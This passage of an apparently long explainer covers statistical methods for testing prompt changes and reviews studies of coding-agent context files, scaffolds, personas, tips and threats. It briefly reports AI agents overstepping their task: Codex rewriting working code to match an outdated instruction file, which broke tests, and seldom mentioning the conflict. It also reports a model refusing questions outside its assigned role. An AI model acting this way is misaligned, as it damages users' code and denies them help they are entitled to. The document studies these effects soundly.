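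Longer experiments have many more possible schedules. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) describes a 35-year-old woman who had occupational therapy after a brain injury. Therapists measured how well she processed information 24 times in an ABAB experiment. Her scores averaged 30 and 54 in the two phases of standard therapy, and 64 and 86 in the two phases of a newer approach. With at least three measurements per phase, there are 455 possible schedules. None of the others would have given such a large difference, so p = 1/455, or 0.002.

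That p-value is valid only if the original researchers drew their schedule at random from those 455 schedules. Each phase had exactly six measurements, which looks more like a fixed plan than a random draw, and Tanious and Onghena chose that set for their illustration. *Power of a randomization test* stresses that researchers must set the range of possible starting dates in advance and then draw from it at random. A deployer who switched prompts when it was convenient can't make the test valid by listing other possible dates afterwards.

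### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If each prompt gets its own independent replies and the failure rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number needed per prompt is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 30% to 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or 290 replies per prompt. A version that uses the average failure rate to calculate the 5% threshold gives about 293. With two prompts, a live test at the help desk would need 586 hard cases, which would take 29 weeks. Detecting a fall from 30% to 10% requires only about 60 replies per prompt, because doubling the effect divides the required number by roughly four.

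Running the same saved cases under both prompts reduces the number further. The table gives the requirements for detecting the 10.5-point drop in the example.

| Design | Different cases needed | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases for each prompt | 524 | 524 |
| Same cases, one run per prompt | 125 | 250 |
| Same cases, three runs per prompt | 52 | 312 |
| Same cases, one run per prompt, four cases from each customer | 238 | 476 |

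Pairing helps this much because some cases are much harder than others. If every case had the same 30% failure rate, pairing would still reduce the number of cases to collect, since each would be used with both prompts, but the team would need the same number of replies. The team's 140 reserved cases are just enough if they all come from different customers.

The last row shows the effect of clustering, which occurs when several cases come from the same source. Clustering multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per source and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same source. With four cases per customer and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. In a comparison of prompts, ρ is the correlation between the differences in score, which may be weaker than the correlation between the scores themselves.

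Clustering can be far worse than this. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The usual 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

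Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlations in the data to widen the interval. Qiu found that methods based only on the test data can fail when the cases come from very few sources. When all 40 coding tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was no second repository to compare with the first. Qiu fixes this by estimating the correlation from earlier results. The help-desk team could do this with last year's conversations, or avoid most of the problem by taking one case per customer.

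### Error bars for small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on the theorem is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred observations. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller tests.

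The problem is clearest when a test finds no failures. If the assistant makes no forbidden promises in 20 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 16%. So does a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then updates on the 20 replies. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these intervals for one prompt, and a Bayesian method for comparing two prompts on the same cases. They also found that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, doesn't fix the problem in small tests.

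For the team's 140 cases, the difference between methods should be modest. But error bars of any kind account only for chance variation, so they would not show whether a scorer missed more promises under one prompt than the other.

### When neighbouring days are alike

In live data, one day's result often resembles the next. Customers angry about a late delivery may write in for most of a week, so a high count on Monday makes a high count on Tuesday more likely. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. *Accommodating Serial Correlation and Sequential Design Elements in Personalized Studies* notes that it is usually stronger when measurements are closer together.

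Suppose the correlation between neighbouring days (autocorrelation) is 0.4 and fades steadily over longer gaps. A 14-day phase then contains about as much information as six independent days. An ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, would count all 14 days as independent and give an interval about a third too narrow. Levin warns that such tests produce too many false positives. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, point out that autocorrelation can also hide a real effect if it works in the opposite direction.

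*Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2020) cites a review which found that 44% of 108 published N-of-1 trials used t-tests, and that most such trials ignore autocorrelation. Tang and Landes developed t-tests that allow for it. With eight pairs of observations, the smallest effect their paired test can detect with 80% power grows from 0.98 to 1.69 standard deviations as the autocorrelation rises from 0 to 0.4. They advise caution with few observations, because the test has to estimate the autocorrelation as well as the effect.

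A randomisation test avoids false alarms from autocorrelation because it keeps the daily counts in their original order and changes only the labels. It can still miss a real effect, since autocorrelation reduces its power. *N-of-1 Trials in Healthcare* describes a study by Wang and Schork in which switching more often made up for some of that loss. For a single AB comparison without a randomised start, *The Permutation Distancing Test for dependent single-case observational AB-phase design data* offers a test that allows for dependence between days, but not for other changes that happen at the same time. An interleaved test on saved requests largely avoids autocorrelation.

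### Failing to find a difference

Suppose the team now tests whether it can save money by deleting a long constitution from its system prompt. Of the 140 cases, 15 fail only without the constitution and 11 fail only with it. The p-value is 0.56, and someone proposes deleting the text because it "makes no difference".

The failure rate rose by 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10. The constitution could therefore be preventing as many as one forbidden promise in every ten hard cases, even though the interval contains zero. Such an interval "establishes neither equality nor equivalence" (*BudgetBench*, 2026).

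To show that two prompts perform about equally well, the team needs an equivalence test. Before running anything, it decides the largest difference it would ignore, say 5 points. It then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise of more than 5 points and the other to rule out a fall of more than 5. Here the 90% interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9, so the team can't claim equivalence.

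Showing equivalence often takes more data than finding an effect. If deleting the constitution makes no difference on average, the team would need about 640 cases, each run once per prompt, for an 80% chance of passing this test. Repeat runs could replace many of those cases if the deletion makes no difference to any individual case, but they help less if it improves some cases and harms others. The team should base the margin on the shop's costs and set it before seeing the interval, because a margin picked afterward can make almost any result look equivalent.

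### Many wordings and lucky stopping points

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of its line and tests each against the old prompt at the 5% level. If all 20 are useless, the chance that at least one appears to make a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 60 practice cases and one run per prompt, the best of the 20 useless versions would seem to cut the rate of forbidden promises by about 10 percentage points on average.

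The best remedy is to choose the winner using the practice cases and test only that version on the 140 reserved cases. This is a single comparison on fresh data, so the usual 5% significance level applies. The measured effect will usually be smaller than it was on the practice cases.

If the team wants to test all 20 versions on the same reserved cases, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and divide 0.05 by 20. Each version then has to reach p < 0.0025, which takes nearly twice as many cases for the same power. The larger shop's eight-block experiment could not meet this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19 and so on, and it stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

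Trying many measures causes the same problem as trying many wordings. A team that looks at promises, refusals, length, tone and customer ratings has five chances to find a difference by chance alone. It should name one main measure in advance and treat unexpected differences in the others as ideas for the next test.

Stopping when the results look good is a harder mistake to notice, because the team may test only one line and one measure. Suppose it plans to collect 500 replies but checks after every 100 and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. A line with no effect will then pass about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten equally spaced checks.

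The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and calculate the result once. If the team wants to be able to stop early, it can plan five equally spaced checks and require p < 0.016 at each. This rule, called the Pocock boundary, keeps the overall risk of a false success at 5%. The team should still stop at once if the new line is clearly harming customers. If it stops a trial for any unplanned reason, it should report when and why, and run a new test before claiming that the line works.

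## Tests of context files and scaffolds for coding agents

Software can score a coding agent by running a project's tests, which is quicker and less open to dispute than reading a help desk's replies. This makes it practical to test context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which developers have adopted quickly. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 repositories, which store a project's code and its history, have adopted the AGENTS.md format.

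### Success rates with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested whether coding agents solve more tasks when they have a context file. They used Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code with a small open model. Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so the researchers had a model write them. They also collected 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own context files. On these tasks, they could compare having no file, a model-written file and the developers' file.

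| Model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, model-written | New tasks, no file | New tasks, model-written | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Averaged over the four models, the developers' files raised the success rate by about 2 points. The model-written files lowered it by about 2 points on the new tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench. None of these effects is statistically significant, and each score on the new tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

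The paper's conclusion has softened over time. The abstract of the first version, from February 2026, said that context files tend to reduce success, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) still summarises the paper that way. The abstract for the ICLR conference says that they bring "no improvement". The later text reports that model-written files marginally reduce success and developers' files marginally increase it. A developer who read only the first abstract might delete a hand-written file that was doing no harm.

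The context files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. But much of the information in the files was already in the repository. Overviews of the code, which agent makers recommend, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the new projects, model-written context files improved success by 2.7% on average. A context file may therefore help more in a project with little other documentation. It may also help more with a less common programming language, since models are trained on a lot of Python.

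### A test that one person ran

Khatri, an independent researcher, ran a smaller experiment that a deployer could copy. Khatri chose three Python projects from about 40 repositories, each with one good context file of 248 to 1,236 words. Each task came from a pull request (a proposed code change) that the project had already accepted. The agent started from the code before the change and got the original description as its prompt. It succeeded only if its code passed all the tests that came with the real change, and it never saw those tests. Khatri blocked access to GitHub and deleted the later history so that the agent couldn't look up the answer.

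Each agent attempted its tasks with no context file, with the whole file in its prompt, and with a set of wiki pages it could open when it wanted. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17 tasks, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of those. Each agent repeated each task three times in each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs. Khatri capped the cost of a Claude run at $6, so the 135 scored Claude runs cost at most $810.

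| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages on demand | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Putting the file in the prompt raised the total by one run for one agent and lowered it by one for the other. The wiki condition is harder to interpret because it changed what the agent could read as well as how the agent got it. For two of the projects, the wiki had about 10 and 18 times as many words as the file.

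Khatri's equivalence tests put every difference between conditions below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These bounds are weaker than they look. In Khatri's own simulations, a test of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The bounds also come from resampling the same 15 or 17 tasks, a method that Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable in small tests. Most of the tasks passed every time or failed every time in all three conditions, so resampling them will keep giving differences near zero, but it can't show how the file would affect kinds of task missing from the sample. Khatri presents the bounds as a description of the data, not as proof of equivalence.

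Khatri tried to avoid tasks that an agent always fails or always solves by screening 84 candidates with Codex and adding four that it sometimes solved. On those four, Codex passed 58% of runs without a file and 42% in each of the other conditions, a difference of two runs in 12. But six of the 15 tasks shared with Claude Code were borderline for only one of the two agents. Claude Code solved one of them in all nine runs, while Codex solved it in six. On another, Claude Code succeeded in four runs and Codex in none. A deployer should therefore screen tasks with the agent that will do the work, and screen them again after changing models.

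Khatri suggests this could also explain why earlier studies of context files seemed to disagree, since one used Codex and the other Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both.

A better explanation for the lack of an effect is that the agents failed on design or detail. Khatri looked at the runs that nearly passed and found none that a fact in a context file would have fixed. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri then ran two of these tasks again, 36 times in all. Where an agent had failed every time without the file, it also failed every time with it.

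Khatri first sorted tasks by difficulty using the number of turns the agent took, a mistake other testers could easily make. Codex records a whole session as one turn, so the sorting program dropped eight hard tasks as trivial. Khatri recovered them by counting tool calls instead.

### Time and cost

Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files raised the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average. The developers' own files raised it by 19% at most and added about three steps per task. Agents with a file searched more, read more and ran more tests. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 16% on SWE-bench and 21% on the new tasks, with no significant change in success.

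Lulla and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had Codex redo 124 pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines of code. The file reduced the median running time by 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of output tokens (the text that the agent itself writes) by 17%.

The two studies don't contradict each other on task success, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure it. They inspected 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't test whether the code worked. An agent that gives up on a hard part of a task would also finish sooner.

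The findings on cost are also at least partly compatible. Output made up less than 2% of the tokens in Lulla and colleagues' runs, and nearly all the rest was text that the agent read. The total number of tokens did not change significantly, so an agent can write less and finish sooner without using fewer tokens overall. The files also differed, because Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions, while a model wrote many of the files in the other study.

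Even when developers had written the files, agents took more steps in one study and less time in the other, and this difference remains unexplained. Lulla and colleagues suspect that a description of the project saves the agent some exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that saving and didn't find it.

In one of Khatri's three projects, a compiler called opshin, the context file saved time without improving the code. The file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the wiki. The average attempt took about 45 minutes without the file and 34 with either version.

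This effect is plausible, because the agent could otherwise learn how slow the tests were only by running them. But the evidence is weak. Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, the comparison of times covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such change. Khatri also treats the steady fall from 3.7 to 1.7 as a sign of a growing dose, but the opshin wiki had the same content as the file, so the dose did not grow. A team whose agent wastes time on slow tests could still try the warning, count the full test runs and have an answer within a day or two.

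### Whether agents follow the file

Developers also disagree about how to arrange a context file, for example how long it should be and where to put the important rules. McMillan tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". A program can detect this comment reliably, and the agent wrote it in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the file.

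| Feature of the file | Versions, in order | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradiction in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. McMillan's analysis gives positive evidence that the effects of length and contradiction are close to zero, but it can't exclude effects of up to about 6 points for position and the number of files. The results come from files of up to 500 lines and one very simple rule, so they might not hold for longer files or for rules that take judgement.

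The contradiction result is surprising because the second file contained an instruction not to put any such comments inside functions. McMillan tested that conflict only with the rule in the middle or at the end of the main file.

The task made a much bigger difference. The agent followed the rule in 84% of functions when it built a button, 71% when it built an analytics page and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It also tended to stop following the rule as a session went on. For analytics-page functions in component files, which hold the parts of a page, the share with the comment fell from 98% for the first three functions to 66% for the fourth to fifteenth and 14% after that. Nepal and colleagues' career chatbot likewise kept to its length limit less often late in a session.

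McMillan found the decline while exploring the data and did not randomise the order in which the agent wrote its functions, so the later functions may have been of a kind that the agent would have left unmarked at any point. In page and layout files, the rate stayed high throughout. Even so, a developer who checks only the first few functions could easily miss that the agent has stopped following a rule by the end.

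These figures are only manipulation checks, and an agent that obeys a rule can still make the code worse. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines rules that were out of date. It cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 74% of instruction files had never changed since they were added.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require "print" for progress reports when every existing module used a logging system. They covered 16 kinds of convention and, for each kind, swapped the two conventions in some projects so that a model's bias toward one would cancel out. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project four times, twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal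 instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a project's documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file | 90.1% | Under 9% |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
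| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the outdated file anyway. Codex seldom mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

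The share of choices that matched the code rose about 22-fold, well above Glasziou and colleagues' threshold of 10, so a user could see the change in a handful of runs. The change was also in which source the agent trusts, and an instruction can specify that completely, unlike the skill that Khatri's agents lacked.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the text reaches the model. The context file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, and companies train models to prioritize instructions. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it by delivering the same text in different ways. The sentence also has two parts, so testing a version that only asked for a list of inconsistencies would show whether looking for conflicts was enough to change the agent's choices.

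In all 40 projects in the study, the code was right and the file was wrong. The main risk is the opposite case, which the study left out. A team moving from "print" to logging might update its file first, while most of the code still uses "print". An agent that followed the sentence would then keep writing code in the old style. Such a team would do better to ask only for the list of conflicts, or to name the rules that override existing code.

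### Whether the wording of the rules matters

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make two much broader claims. They argue that almost any set of rules helps, regardless of its content, and that prohibitions help while positive instructions harm. They collected 679 context files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times, at a cost of about $2,000. They had the agent try each of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench three times, then kept 58 that it had solved once or twice.

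For the first claim, they ran each of the 58 tasks once in each of eight conditions.

| Rules in the context file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Hand-picked best practices | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
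| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

No set of rules did significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven sets doing better, which would happen by chance 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷) if each comparison were a separate coin toss. But all seven comparisons use the same 58 runs without rules, so if those runs were unlucky, every set of rules would look good. If all eight conditions were equally effective, the one without rules would come last about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the rules help.

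Their other experiments suggest that those runs were unlucky. When they ran the same 58 tasks without rules three more times, the agent solved 60.3%. Two of the seven sets did better than that, one did the same and four did worse. On a subset of 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with 18 hand-picked rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% with none. Zhang and colleagues report these numbers and attribute part of the gap to variation between runs. Together, the results don't show that rules raised the success rate, so they can't show that random rules raise it as much as good ones.

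To test the second claim, the researchers removed the 18 rules one at a time, the same method Anthropic used to trace a fault to its length limits. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points (p = 0.016). Two other prohibitions seemed to help, by 6 and 9 points, while four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", seemed to do harm. The remaining 11 rules changed the success rate by 5 points or less.

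If the seven rules with larger effects had been sorted into helpful and harmful at random, the helpful group would have matched the prohibitions exactly one time in 35 (p = 0.03). This p-value depends on the threshold the researchers chose for counting a difference as an effect. Raising the threshold from 5 points to 10 gives p = 0.25, and a test without a threshold gives p = 0.13. The result for refactoring is also not significant after correction for 18 comparisons.

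In another experiment, they took 17 tasks that the agent usually solved and added one rule at a time. The rule against installing new dependencies, one of the three that had seemed to help earlier, was among the worst, with four failures compared with two when the tasks were rerun with no rules.

The rule against refactoring is still sensible to try. SWE-bench rewards small repairs that leave everything else working, and an agent that reorganises nearby code is likely to break something. The same rule could do harm on a task that calls for a thorough redesign. Phrasing a rule as "do" or "do not" probably matters less than whether the agent tends to make the mistake the rule is meant to prevent.

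### Changing the scaffold

Changing the software around a model can affect success much more than these context files did. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored partly on how few actions the player needs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that the perfect score depended on a "provider adapter".

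ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the adapter in an account of the model's predecessor from September. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can continue them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with each setup at six levels of reasoning effort.

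| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% with the standard scaffold against 99.9% with the adapter, uses each scaffold's best effort setting. At equal effort, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points with the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapter, so testing the effort setting with only one scaffold would give the wrong answer for the other.

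The model and the games stay the same within each row, so the difference between the columns measures the whole adapter's effect on this model in this test. The reasoning and the condensing changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the adapter is responsible. It also doesn't show how much another company's model would gain, or whether a coding agent would gain at all. A coding agent can often recover lost information by rereading its files, while a model playing one of these games has fewer ways to get it back.

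The comparison also doesn't show how much of the result is due to the scaffold and how much to the model. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the September result to the scaffold, but the model still plays the games. The adapter lets it use reasoning that the standard scaffold discards. The choice of model also affects the score. With the standard scaffold, the best score rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, the older model had already scored 99.9%, which left almost no room for the newer one to show an improvement.

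ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard scaffold compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A deployer usually cares about the adapter score after choosing a model, but needs the standard scaffold score when choosing between companies.

To find out which part of a scaffold helps, a tester has to change one part at a time. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) did this with an agent's tools in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* They kept the model and the surrounding software fixed and compared the agent's normal tools with two restricted sets, one that allowed only shell commands and one that allowed only running code. They tested each set on both calculation tasks and changes to existing software, because a restriction that suits one may not suit the other.

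For the adapter, the same approach would need four conditions: neither feature, preserved reasoning alone, condensed conversations alone, and both. The fourth is necessary because one feature's effect can depend on the other. Preserved reasoning makes a conversation longer, so it may be of little use in a long game unless the software also condenses the conversation. A deployer who adds a memory and a new retry rule to an agent in the same week could test them in the same four combinations, keeping the context file and model version fixed.

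## Tests of personas, threats and written values

Deployers often advise each other to tell the model that it is a world-class expert, say please, offer a tip or make a threat. None of these additions gives the model information about the task. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have tested these techniques one at a time in a series called Prompting Science, by giving models hard exam questions many times with and without the recommended words. Ethical rules in a prompt are harder to test because they are meant to change what a model does, which exam scores don't measure.

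### Saying please

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the subject score 65%. Each model answered every question 100 times under each of four prompts. The standard prompt included instructions for formatting the answer, and another left them out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

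The researchers had 100 answers to each question, so they had to decide how many must be right for the question to count as correct. The conclusion about the formatting instruction depends on that threshold.

| A question counts as correct if the model is right in | Effect of removing the instruction, GPT-4o | Effect of removing the instruction, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | −8.6 points | −12.1 points |
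| At least 90 runs | −5.6 points | −10.1 points |
| At least 51 runs | −1.5 points | +1.5 points |

The losses in the top row are statistically significant, unlike the differences in the bottom row. A deployer who can't tolerate any inconsistency should keep the instruction, while one who asks each question several times and takes the majority answer could drop it. The help desk sends each customer a single reply, so it needs the plain average over all runs, which none of these standards gives.

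Meincke and colleagues also report that under the strictest standard, a correct answer in all 100 runs, neither model did significantly better than random guessing. This comparison is unfair to the models because its baseline is the 25% success rate of a single guess. GPT-4o met the standard on about 30% of the questions, while somebody who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

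GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly between "Please" and "I order you" under any standard. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" under the loosest standard (p = 0.006), but this was one of 36 comparisons and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The wording greatly changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some individual questions. On one question, the model was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other wording. The 20 largest differences that Meincke and colleagues list, ten in each direction, average 36 points in size. Because they nearly cancel, all 20 together change the average over the 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

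A likely explanation is that the model gives two answers almost equal probability on some questions, so any change in the opening words can change which answer is more probable. The study used a temperature of zero, at which a slight shift in probability can change the answer in most of the 100 runs. But the word "please" gives no information about physics, so it shifts the model towards the wrong answer on about as many questions as it does towards the right one.

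Someone who tries "please" on three questions could therefore see a large improvement or a large decline, and running each question 100 times would only confirm the effect on those three. If the same request arrives every day, it may be worth testing several wordings of it. For new requests, the average effect across questions is the better forecast.

### Tips and threats

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), an early test of tipping, took the idea from a social media post. It added endings to its prompts, ranging from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000 for a perfect response, and ran them on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Wharton's *Prompting Science Report 3* (August 2025) then tested both tips and Sergey Brin's claim about threats on five models. In general, neither tips nor threats significantly affected the models' scores, although scores on individual questions again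 rose in some cases and fell in others.

This counts against Brin's remark that "all models" tend to do better under threat, at least for hard exam questions. He did not name any particular kind of work, and he could still be right about others.

### Expert personas

The advice to give a model a role carries more authority, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all recommended it in their guides. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested it on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law. Others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The test used the 198 GPQA questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.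 Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

No expert role reliably raised any model's score on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models made no significant gains with any expert role, and nine comparisons showed significant losses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. All five expert roles improved its MMLU-Pro score, and the engineering expert added 8.9 points (interval from 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Its GPQA score rose 9.8 points when it was told to play a young child (p = 0.005), but this may well be luck, because testing three ignorant roles on six models makes 18 comparisons on GPQA alone, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.003.

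Ignorant roles lowered accuracy more consistently than expert roles raised it. The toddler role lowered it in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal. On o4-mini, all three ignorant roles lowered the GPQA score. These drops show that a role can change a model's answers, so the expert roles probably didn't fail just because the models ignored them. A model playing a toddler can withhold an answer it would otherwise have given, but an expert role doesn't give the model new knowledge.

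Every prompt in the experiment kept a standard system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so Basil and colleagues compared the expert personas with a baseline that already had a mild role. This probably matters little, since Meincke and colleagues found no noticeable change in average scores when they removed the same sentence.

A role can also reduce the range of questions a model will answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A shop that calls its assistant a refund specialist should check that it still answers questions about delivery.

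The makers of the models in these tests have since released several newer generations. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. Anyone repeating this work on current models would probably need much harder questions to keep scores well below the maximum.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of tone, layout or conduct. Basil and colleagues think roles may still be valuable for tone and perspective, and Meincke calls them "immensely useful" for the different kinds of response they produce. If the help-desk team gives its assistant the role of a patient shop clerk, it should have people score the replies for patience, which GPQA does not measure.

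### More detailed rules

In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested whether precise rules work better than encouragement when models write code. They wrote five system prompts, from 21 to 117 tokens long, each adding a rule to the previous one. Four open models wrote 230 Java functions and 230 Python functions. The request contained no worked examples, three fixed ones, or three chosen for their similarity to the task. With three ways of sampling and scoring the answers, this made 360 configurations.

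The table shows how often the code passed all its tests in Java, with one answer per task at a temperature of zero.

| Model and examples | Basic prompt | Plus: follow the function's signature | Plus: handle invalid inputs | Plus: reason first | Plus: cover edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, none | 32.6% | 35.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 32B, none | 37.4% | 37.4% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 39.6% |
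| Qwen 32B, three fixed | 7.0% | 17.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 27.8% |

The small model did significantly worse with the three longest prompts. The large model improved slightly when given no examples, but only the 42.6% result was significantly better than the result with its basic prompt. In Python, none of the added rules made a significant difference under the same conditions.

The bottom row shows how a prompt test can mislead when the deployment already has a problem. A team whose requests included those three examples could quadruple its success rate by improving its rules. It would gain more by deleting the examples, because even the best score with them is lower than the large model's worst score without them.

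Because every prompt contains all the earlier rules, the study can't show what any later rule does by itself. Its models are also small or fairly old. The results still rule out the idea that each extra constraint makes the code a bit more reliable.

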